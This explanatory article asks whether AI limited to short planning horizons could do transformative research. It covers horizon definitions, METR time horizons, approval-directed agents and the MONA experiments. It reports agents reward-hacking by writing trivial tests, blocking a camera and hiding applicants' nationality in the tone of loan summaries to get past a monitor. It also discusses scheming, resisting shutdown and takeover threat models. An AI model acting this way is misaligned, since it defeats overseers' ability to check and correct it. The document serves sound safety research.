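# Can AI That Plans Only Short Steps Do Transformative Research and Engineering?

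## What it means for an AI to plan over a short horizon

Short-horizon AI is AI whose planning, training and goals extend only to the end of one short step of work, such as a single experiment, one lemma in a proof or one change to a program. The idea belongs to AI safety research, where many people expect the gravest dangers to come from systems that pursue long-term goals. Some of them propose using short-horizon AI instead. The AI would take one step at a time, and a human overseer would judge each step, decide what comes next and combine the steps into a long project. Critics doubt that this can produce a breakthrough. They argue that a breakthrough depends on a research strategy, a long-range choice of which questions, methods and tools to pursue and when to drop them, and that such a strategy cannot be divided into steps that make sense individually.

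"Horizon" has at least four meanings in this dispute, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another. The meanings are easier to tell apart once it is clear what a system does when it plans.

### Choosing by consequences

The kind of planning discussed here is called consequentialist reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition*, in the online AI alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, explains that a system reasons this way when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. The system must therefore forecast the outcome of each option and rank those outcomes. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, and it also applies to a burglar who chooses a window because he expects it to get him into the house.

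Yudkowsky's everyday example is a traveller who goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later. A chemist might reason the same way when a reaction yields half of what it should and she suspects either damp solvent or a spent catalyst. Repeating the reaction with everything fresh might restore the yield, but she would still not know the cause. Drying the solvent but keeping the old catalyst should give a high yield if the solvent is to blame and a low one if the catalyst is. She picks that experiment because she expects a different result for each cause, and she is planning only to about the end of the afternoon.

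A rat that has learned a maze can behave as if it were planning. Food at the end of the maze reinforced a series of turns, and the rat repeats them, perhaps without forecasting anything. Yudkowsky calls behaviour "pseudoconsequentialist" when past results shaped it without any explicit forecast, and gives natural selection and a program that has learned to play Pong as examples. An AI could therefore act in ways that lead to distant results because it forecasts those results, or because similar actions led to them during training.

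### Four things called a horizon

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a system looks when it compares the consequences of its options. A chess engine that searches deep into the tree of moves and replies has a long horizon, measured in moves. But it predicts only what happens on the board, up to the end of the game. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a person who chooses a move to win a game, in order to win a tournament, rent a car with the prize money, and drive to the supermarket for milk.

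A system's *goal horizon* is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. For the chess engine it is the end of the game, however many moves ahead the engine searches. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman define a system's goal as whatever most simply explains its past actions, so identifying the goal requires no access to the system's inner workings. They count winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given load and choosing stocks to hold for a week as short-term goals, and a strategy to maximise a company's value over a decade as a long-term one. They classify goals by complexity and the number of people involved as well as by time. Designing the bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it.

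The *training horizon* is how far back in time a later reward can reinforce an earlier action during training. Here the mathematics is short. In reinforcement learning, a method that makes an action more likely when reward follows it, the usual score for an action taken at step i is

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 1, a reward fifty steps later still strengthens the action at step i. With γ = 0 only r(i) survives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call training of this second kind myopic, and they build a method for supervising AI around it.

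Language models in their basic form are trained over a horizon of one step, yet their behaviour can be coherent over much longer stretches. Training scores such a model only on its prediction of the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Barak and Edelman point out that a model maximising its total score over a long passage of its own writing could cheat by repeating "blah". The first few would score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" is nearly certain and scores well. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they discuss, did not do this, as one would expect if training never rewarded it for accepting low scores early in return for higher ones later. Still, as Farquhar and colleagues note, models trained on single tokens produce coherent paragraphs.

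What engineers call an episode doesn't determine the training horizon either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as a game or conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training actually penalises a model for neglecting consequences. He imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. If training teaches it to pass the reward on, the real horizon is longer than a day, even if engineers call each day an episode. By his account, researchers have run this test with simple agents, and a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm taught them to take the 1 unit, though he adds that the outcome depends on the algorithm.

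Training horizon and goal horizon can also differ, and this is the gap that worries safety researchers most. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A system that aims for coins within ten minutes and one that aims for coins over all time may earn the same reward, so training does not directly favor the first. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for results a trillion years away, yet some people try to shape the very distant future. Barak and Edelman think the danger is smaller. They argue that a long-term goal would emerge *consistently* from short-term training only if it correlated with the short-term objective. They allow in a footnote that training in short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning a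 system designed to have such goals.

That leaves *task length*, which is a property of the work and not of the system. It is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI completes, and it underlies the best-known measurement in this area, the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on most of some 170 tasks. The shortest examples take seconds (pick the shell script out of four file names). One that takes eight hours asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve:

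probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Models succeeded 80% of the time at task lengths four to six times shorter than h, and since the curve is symmetric, they should succeed about 20% of the time at lengths four to six times longer than h.

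METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an AI spends on them, though newspaper readers could easily take a horizon of some hours to mean that an AI works alone for that long. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. An agent can also run for a long time because it is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that needed to get the address of a code repository from a colleague. It messaged the wrong person and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. Wang, Wen and colleagues also remark that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

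Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts different kinds of tasks on one scale, but the measure depends on who is doing the work. On a set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks would take a person extremely long and an AI very little time. METR's tasks also come from software and research engineering, and by January 2026 it had relatively few left that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026).

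Task length provides no information about a model's goals. A model that completes eight hours' worth of programming may plan a few edits at a time and aim only to pass the tests. But task length matters for the proposal to keep AI to short steps, because it limits how much work can go into one step. As task length grows, an overseer could assign a day's or a week's work and still call it one step, and the model would plan further ahead within that step.

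### Why a short horizon might be safer

Computing power, money and continuing to run are useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky attributes behaviour such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers to a degree of consequentialist reasoning combined with some grasp of the relevant subject. An AI doesn't need malice to behave this way. But these measures usually require some sacrifice now for a later benefit, and the AI's planning horizon determines how much of that benefit counts.

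If extra hardware costs 1 unit now and returns 0.3 in each later period, a system that counts only three later periods recovers 0.9 and does better not to buy it. Over four periods it recovers 1.2, so buying is worthwhile. A resource with cost c and return r per period is worth buying only if the horizon exceeds c/r periods, which here is three and a third. Discounting has a similar effect. A system with an infinite horizon and discount factor γ values the returns at 0.3γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the cost of 1 only when γ is above roughly 0.77. At γ = 0, the system gives later returns no value.

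The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown. If a system's objective covers only the current step, it loses nothing by being switched off between steps, and any effort to prevent that is wasted.

This reduces the incentive, but the effect depends on prices. Hardware that cost 0.2 would pay for itself in the first period. A shutdown in the middle of a step also still forfeits the reward for that step, so the system has some reason to avoid it, and more reason the longer the step is. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system whose goals end with the episode can still feign good behaviour to keep power until then, and that if the episode is long, this closely resembles long-range scheming.

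The example also uses "the horizon" for what are really three of the four horizons. The goal horizon determines which returns matter to the system, and the planning horizon determines which of those it foresees. The training horizon matters even without foresight. If later rewards reinforced acquiring hardware often enough during training, a system could do it out of habit, much as the rat repeats its turns. The definition of short-horizon AI therefore requires all three to be short.

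Farquhar and colleagues make the claim exact for training, using a diagram of which quantities influence which. They say an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could raise its reward by controlling that quantity directly. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent acting at step i an incentive to control every state and reward from i to the end of the run. Under their method, the agent has an incentive to control only the present state and rewards. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the person who judges the step. The proof covers only what training encourages, and they warn that a system may pursue multi-step schemes for other reasons, for instance because its developers gave it a "character" that leads it to.

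### How much is enough

A safe system is easy to build if it doesn't have to do much. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But people want short-horizon AI to do transformative work, meaning work that changes the course of the economy or of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. That description covers two quite different standards.

The lower bar is a large acceleration of research and development. AI that helped medicine or materials science make several decades of progress in one decade would meet it, even if the gain came from thousands of modest results, none of them decisive.

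Yudkowsky's bar, the pivotal act, is far more demanding. Arbital defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" at first also covered catastrophes on that scale, but by late 2021 alignment researchers were using it only for good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning that they settle, or drastically improve, humanity's chances of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis would not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but still not pivotal. Candidates include a great enhancement of human intelligence, a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, and an AI that scans fifty researchers' brains and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving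 them centuries to work on alignment.

The Arbital entry deliberately defines "pivotal act" narrowly. Almost anything can be said to have some relevance to the fate of the world through economic growth or friendlier relations between states, so the entry rules out contributions to "a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. That excludes most of what an acceleration of research consists of. Someone can therefore believe, without contradiction, that short-horizon AI would speed up science enormously but never perform a pivotal act. Whether this higher bar is the right one is disputed, and Carlsmith, for one, does not take the framing for granted.

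### Three questions inside one

Carlsmith gives a toy example of a short-horizon AI helping with a task that takes more than a year. You want to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but you do not know how. An AI suggests a plan and then, as events unfold, the next moves. It aims only for your approval of its current suggestion. If you can recognise good moves that you could not have thought of yourself, the AI's best way to win that approval is to suggest moves that really do lead to the money.

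The case is simple because it assumes answers to three questions that are open for research and engineering. One is whether transformative work needs a long-range strategy. Much of it may accumulate from good local choices, which would leave the overseer little to link together. The answer may well differ between the two bars, since many unconnected improvements could add up to a general speed-up but clearly could not produce fifty running copies of human minds.

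If a strategy is necessary, developing it one step at a time depends on the steps being *checkable*, meaning that the overseer can recognise their value without having been able to invent them. Steps that are useful only because they make later ones possible, such as building an instrument, are hard to judge. Carlsmith grants that a task like Yudkowsky's favourite example, building steerable nanotechnology, might be too hard for people even to supervise.

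Short steps can add up to a long project in several ways, depending on who holds the strategy. In the billion-dollar case, the person sets the goal and the AI comes up with most of the ideas for reaching it. A research director might instead hold the whole plan and use the AI only to carry out each step quickly. This keeps the AI's own horizon shortest but limits the project to strategies that a person can devise. A second AI could also link the steps, but the system as a whole would then have a long horizon again, even if each step was short.

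## The proposal that people judge and link an AI's short steps

Advocates of short-horizon AI think it could produce long and ambitious work if people judged and linked its steps. They think some of that work could be beyond what the overseer could have planned alone, and that no system would have to pursue a distant goal.

### One turn of the loop

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a critical essay on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. Suppose the laser is the most expensive part. The overseer decides that this stage of the project is to find out whether a cheaper laser would work. The AI compares several steps it could propose, such as measuring the range of three cheap lasers on a test bench, simulating a more sensitive receiver, or collecting price quotes. The overseer scores each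 step by how much she expects it to help the project in the long run. She might give the bench test 0.8, the simulation 0.5 and the quotes 0.3. A technician runs the bench test and finds that all three lasers fall a third short of the required range. The overseer sees the result and decides whether to try a better receiver, look for other lasers or give up on cheap ones.

The overseer does all the looking ahead when she scores the steps. She gives the bench test 0.8 because she expects the answer to settle where the money goes next, and the AI only has to predict her score. This also lets a short-horizon AI take steps that make later work possible. If the overseer sees that a new measuring instrument would make a dozen later experiments possible, she gives a high score to building it, and the AI proposes it even though it gains nothing from those experiments.

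The disappointing result clearly changes the next stage. It is less clear whether it should also change the bench test's score, and versions of the proposal differ on this. If good results raised the scores of past steps, the AI could score higher by proposing tests that were likely to make the project look good, or by arranging one step so that a later one would look successful.

### Ratings in place of goals

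The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent of this kind in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which reproduces his essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* formalises this as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action. In chess, Arthur would make the move he expects Hugh to rate best, rather than choosing moves in order to win as a goal-directed program does.

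Christiano accepts that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Hugh still has reasons to use Arthur instead of doing the job himself. Arthur mostly predicts how Hugh would rate an action instead of asking him, so Hugh can supervise many agents and spend little time on each. The imagined Hugh can also think about a decision for longer than the real one could, with assistants and powerful computers to help him. And Hugh can rate much smaller decisions. If he rates how a chess program explores the tree of possible moves, and not only the move it finally picks, Christiano thinks the program could become much smarter than Hugh.

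The ratings have to reflect what is at stake as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should mark recklessness down severely and excess caution only slightly. If waiting at a safe bridge earns 0.995 instead of 0, waiting has an expected rating just above 0.995, so Arthur waits. Someone overseeing a research project faces the same problem with an experiment that might destroy the only sample.

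Christiano argued that the design is safe because mistakes in it do limited harm. A system with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has reason to hide the error, whereas if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur merely works carelessly and somebody soon notices. That seems right for careless ratings, but less so if Arthur is good at predicting which bad actions Hugh will overrate. Christiano saw this problem and proposed that Hugh's approval also govern Arthur's internal decisions, so that searching for loopholes in Hugh's judgement would itself get a poor rating. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without bringing goal-directed reasoning back inside it.

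### Dividing a question among short-lived reasoners

An overseer needs help to judge steps outside her own field, and Christiano proposed that the AI could provide it. Arthur, the AI, could advise Hugh, the overseer, on his ratings, or even oversee a more capable successor. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* identifies Iterated Distillation and Amplification as the set of methods Christiano's programme hoped to use to build approval-directed agents.

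Amplification gives a person a group of AI assistants, each able to do only what a person could do in, say, an hour. She splits a hard question into ten parts, hands them out and combines the answers. Distillation then trains a new model to give the group's combined answer directly. The new model replaces the assistants and the cycle starts again. If nothing went wrong, the first round would produce a model with the benefit of 11 hours of thought, the second 111 and the third 1,111, although no reasoner worked for more than an hour or saw more than its own part. On a long project, an overseer could then judge a proposed step by having a whole tree of assistants examine it.

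The proposal requires someone to split the question well at every level, and a bad split at the top spoils all the work beneath it. Yudkowsky also disputes that combining safe pieces of this kind produces a safe and capable system.

Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reviewing scientific literature, made the division of tasks into a general programme. Its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes process-based systems, which people build by breaking a task into parts they understand and supervising the reasoning in each part. It contrasts them with outcome-based systems, which people train as a whole on their final results. *The spectrum* (2022), a part of the essay, gives the example of a process-based system helping someone decide whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial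 and whether its subjects resembled this person, drops the ones that fail and summarises the rest. An overseer can review every step without knowing how the supplements affected anyone.

Apart from any safety benefit, process supervision can train AI on work whose results take years to appear. Training an AI on a vaccine's effects over thirty years would mean waiting thirty years, so training on outcomes favours work with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules, though they had never watched such a telescope unfold in space. The example suits the proposal because few projects are as long or as intricate, but people had already worked out the telescope's modules and how to combine them. For AI, Ought describes the fundamental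 problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that each make sense independently, and allows that the system might do this itself.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI consists of many separate services with defined roles and no single agent runs the whole. One service might design a circuit to a given specification and budget. Ought places this scheme between the two kinds of system, because people understand each service's role but judge the service by its outcomes. A service could therefore learn to plan over its entire task, so its planning horizon would stay short only if the task were short.

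OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, an early comparison of the two ways of training, tested feedback on each reasoning step against feedback on the final answer, using a set of maths problems called MATH. Feedback on the steps gave significantly better performance, even when the researchers judged it by final answers. This is weak evidence about research, because the steps in a school-style maths solution are about as easy to check as steps get, while the worth of a research step may not be clear for years.

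### Cutting off later reward

An AI that is scored on every step can still learn to plan ahead, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early step with the high scores it makes possible later. The AI can then learn a series of steps that each look good but together earn a high total score in a way nobody wanted. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking when no single step would be enough to do it.

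Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), changes what the training maximises. Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and later rewards, MONA maximises, at step i, only

r(i) + approval(i)

Here r(i) is the reward the environment gives immediately, such as a point for a passed test. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the project. Nothing that happens at step i+1 or later changes the reward for step i.

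In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can give an agent foresight. The overseer who sets the reward can look ahead and give more reward to actions that seem useful later. Or the optimisation can pass later rewards back to the actions that led to them, which gives reinforcement learning most of its power and also lets it find strategies that no one understands. MONA keeps only the overseer's foresight. She does not need to detect a bad plan, because its first step earns no extra approval if she does not see the point of the plan. The agent also has no reason to learn excellent plans that make no sense to her.

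### What the agents did

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In each, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same supervision and differed only in whether later rewards were used to train earlier steps.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. As an invented example, suppose that a set of ten varied tests and a set of ten trivial ones each earn 0.1 because all the tests are correct. The agent's code then passes seven of the varied tests, earning 0.7, or all of the trivial ones, earning 1. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 0.8 and the trivial ones with 1.1, which pushes the agent towards trivial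 tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so it gives the agent no reason to switch from one kind to the other.

The ordinary agent learned to cheat. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent during training but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. This pattern held across ten training runs of each agent. The MONA agent still tried trivial tests during training, so a failure to discover the trick does not explain its better behaviour.

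In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised its summaries.

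The ordinary agent had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was neutral to favourable. For the same teacher described as English, it emphasized her extremely low margin. When the researchers swapped the nationality and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not. The team once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, which rewarded the model for doing so, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

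The third environment is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box earns a point, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent cheats by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Its approval was calculated from how an ideal, honest player would fare from each position, so the overseer's foresight was perfect by construction.

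Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the training looked in the grid, and longer horizons made cheating more common. When they added noise to the approval, an agent trained over a single step often failed at the task, but there was usually a middle horizon at which agents succeeded without cheating. If blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before cheating appeared, but in practice nobody would know how many steps the easiest trick takes.

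These results show that an agent can learn a useful task without later rewards, and that leaving those rewards out removes an incentive to cheat. But the environments with language models have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments so that cheating would be easy to see. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it did not, so they had nothing to compare. All of these experiments are much shorter than a research project.

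### Where the approval comes from

MONA requires the overseer to judge how good an action seems for the future without waiting to see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in the loan environment by having an unchanging copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then using the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, and the copy's decisions followed the signal. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources a rater might use, but this experiment is a strong reason not to use it in training.

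An overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees, from ignoring them to copying them. At the cautious end, she approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is very safe but rules out most of what makes the AI useful, since evaluating a plan is easier than making and carrying one out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on from there. She could also ask a prediction market, but in the loan example traders might notice the hint about nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the price, and she would approve the hint without understanding why. At the far end, she waits for the final result and scores every step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

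Results can still guide the project under this rule. In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader imagines an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". She then sees that the menu has opened, approves going back, and approves the "Book" link. The mistake wastes two clicks. The commenter even recommends letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each click before she scores it, because that seems safe and prevents silly errors. By the same reasoning, the overseer in the lidar project could mark down a bench test that broke the bench, but not one that gave disappointing results about lasers.

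Heath, an independent researcher, used the grid world to test whether a fallible overseer can give good enough approval. He replaced the perfect approval with simple statistical models that estimated, for each move, the chance of intended behaviour and the chance of cheating, and he used the difference as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His result leaves open whether imperfect approval prevented cheating or just taught the agent too little.

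### Finding a path the overseer could not have found

An overseer who can score steps well may achieve things she could not have achieved alone, such as making a billion dollars, in Carlsmith's example. His opponents argue that only an AI with long-range goals could do a task like this, because it takes long-range optimisation beyond human ability. Carlsmith grants that the task takes long-range optimisation in some sense, but denies that it needs an AI with long-range goals, because recognising a good plan can be much easier than producing one.

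Suppose the AI suggests in March that you buy an unfashionable patent, and explains which manufacturers will soon need it. You would never have found the patent yourself, but you can read it, call the manufacturers and see why buying it makes sense. In June one of the manufacturers withdraws, and the AI suggests licensing the patent to a competitor instead. Because the AI aims only for your approval of its current suggestion, it gains nothing from having influence next year. Carlsmith thinks it may be best to regard the AI as a series of agents, each optimising over a very short time.

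Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result for MONA. Suppose a human expert would take step A, and would then have a 0.5 probability of completing the project. Shown step B, which had not occurred to her, she correctly estimates that it would raise that probability to 0.6. An AI that maximises her approval takes B. If this happens at every step, the AI provably does at least as well as the expert from any starting point, and it can do better, whereas an AI that purely imitated her could only equal her. The proof assumes that her estimates are exact and that the AI maximises them perfectly.

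The AI must also aim only at approval, and Carlsmith assumes that it is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward process. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* challenges the assumption about aims. To predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve, an AI has to form expectations about the future. Those expectations correlate with high scores, so training may well give the AI preferences about the future itself. Training reinforces these preferences as long as they help the AI satisfy the overseer. They would show only when the AI met an opportunity unlike anything in training, and by then it could be too late to correct them.

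Farquhar and colleagues concede a version of this: an agent might choose a single step that commits its future selves to a course of its own. They note that MONA's training gives the agent no incentive to do so. The same essay tentatively accepts that judging steps in advance removes the reward for grabbing power in the world, but concludes overall that the danger of unintended goals remains about as large as before.

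Carlsmith acknowledges that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon AI into a long-horizon one, and that developers may find it more competitive to train for long-range goals directly. But he thinks much AI safety research doesn't require an AI with long-range goals. Short-horizon models could suggest and run brief experiments, search code for bugs, attempt to break security measures and write papers under supervision. People, perhaps with AI help, would consider whether the results might cause harm in a century.

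### Steps the overseer cannot recognise

The overseer's ability to recognise good steps limits what the arrangement can do. The AI may be far better than she is at finding good steps, but it gains nothing by finding one that she will rate poorly.

The clearest example comes from Go. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and looked like a blunder. After the game, they saw that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves from rewards for the result because winning at Go is perfectly defined. A human overseer judging the move in advance would have scored it low, and Farquhar and colleagues think it would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

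She also has to be hard to fool. Suppose 1% of candidate steps are good, and she approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. From a thousand candidates she would approve nine good steps and about fifty bad ones, so only about 15% of the steps she approved would be good. If she approved only 0.1% of the bad ones, the figure would be about 90%. The rarer good steps are, the fewer bad ones she can approve by mistake. An AI that has learned which bad steps she tends to overrate will propose those, and MONA does not prevent this. Carlsmith's consolation is that she would then get plans that look good and fail, rather than plans for taking over. In a project of small steps the next result would often expose the failure, though a wrong direction in basic research can look promising for years.

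The overseer can partly relax this limit. The AI can explain why an unfamiliar step would work, and she can spend days on the question or commission a study before she scores the step. Explanations also give the AI more ways to persuade her of something false, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the lidar project, she could ask for a small demonstration as a separate step that she could judge. But a step that seems pointless until several others have followed it, and that no small demonstration can support, gets a low score however long she deliberates. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of such steps as worthwhile for strongly superhuman systems, but they did not recommend accepting it for the systems of early 2025, which could do less harm.

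## The argument that long-range planning gives AI little advantage

An overseer who rejects any step whose purpose she cannot see will miss some of the plans a far-sighted AI could have made. How much she loses depends on how good those plans would have been. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that AI plans spanning years would hardly be better than a person's. They expect AI to surpass people in much of software engineering, design and scientific discovery, and they think most of that power will come from systems with short-term goals.

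Barak and Edelman were writing about the fear that an AI with its own goals could take control from humanity. Such an AI would have to beat people using short-term AI, so being more capable than people are today would not be enough. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm wins easily, anyone who keeps to short-term AI falls behind. Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm's advantage to be small, if it has one at all. They think these claims are more likely true than false, and according to a note to readers of the forum LessWrong, the essay fits Barak's views better than Edelman's.

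"Short-term AI" in their sense is a wider category than short-horizon AI, because it limits only a system's goals.

### Work that stands on its own

A programmer, an architect or a scientist produces software, a design or a paper that other people can judge on its merits. The head of a company or country chooses a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has run its course, and people may disagree even then. Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT, and Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whose record is hard to judge even in hindsight. By this division, most research and engineering is short-term work, so the essay matters to anyone hoping to get transformative results from short-horizon AI.

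The essay describes two ways in which AI might help with strategy. An AI adviser suggests a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve a measure that people understand. An AI chief executive follows a strategy whose steps need not make visible progress and whose merits have no short explanation. The essay compares this to a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is an answer to every reply. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, a full explanation six replies deep covers about 730 million (30⁶) lines of play. A board of directors would have to trust such a chief executive blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would.

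Many good strategies presumably lie between these two, hard to find but easy to explain afterwards. Barak and Edelman, like Carlsmith, think that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it, though their brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. An overseer could therefore get much of the benefit of a superior strategist by having it explain its strategies.

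In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, and they presume that the human would now be unnecessary. Their argument therefore depends on the real world differing from chess, and the main difference they offer is that the real world is much harder to predict.

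### How far ahead anyone can see

Barak and Edelman sketch a curve of prediction error against horizon. The error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated forecaster beats the rule of thumb by a wide margin at short range, by less at middle range, and not at all once the curve is flat. They model this on weather, where computer simulation is most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. Technology has made weather forecasts much more accurate, but their accuracy still falls sharply the further ahead they reach.

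When a system is sensitive to starting conditions, even enormous gains in skill or data extend the range of forecasts only modestly. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then makes the forecast useful for two more days. Measurements a thousand times as precise add only about twenty days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. Barak and Edelman think many social and economic systems behave in roughly this way, though they don't claim that these systems meet the formal definition of chaos. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions where effort helps, and to skip both those that a rule of thumb can answer and those where no method beats chance.

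This is convincing for the weather, but it is an analogy when applied to strategy, and they sketched the curve without data on strategic decisions. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected on LessWrong that they had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed bounds, knowing the starting point becomes worthless in the long run. But wealth and technology have no upper limit on any scale that matters yet, and economic growth has continued over long periods without settling down. Nobody can forecast a firm's share price in ten years, but a firm that invests in better machinery now will probably be ahead of one that doesn't.

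Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Simple rules should do better because complicated ones are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy answered that many processes run at once on different timescales, and that the state a fast process settles into helps steer the slower ones. A planner can therefore start from the slow processes and work back to what the fast ones need to do.

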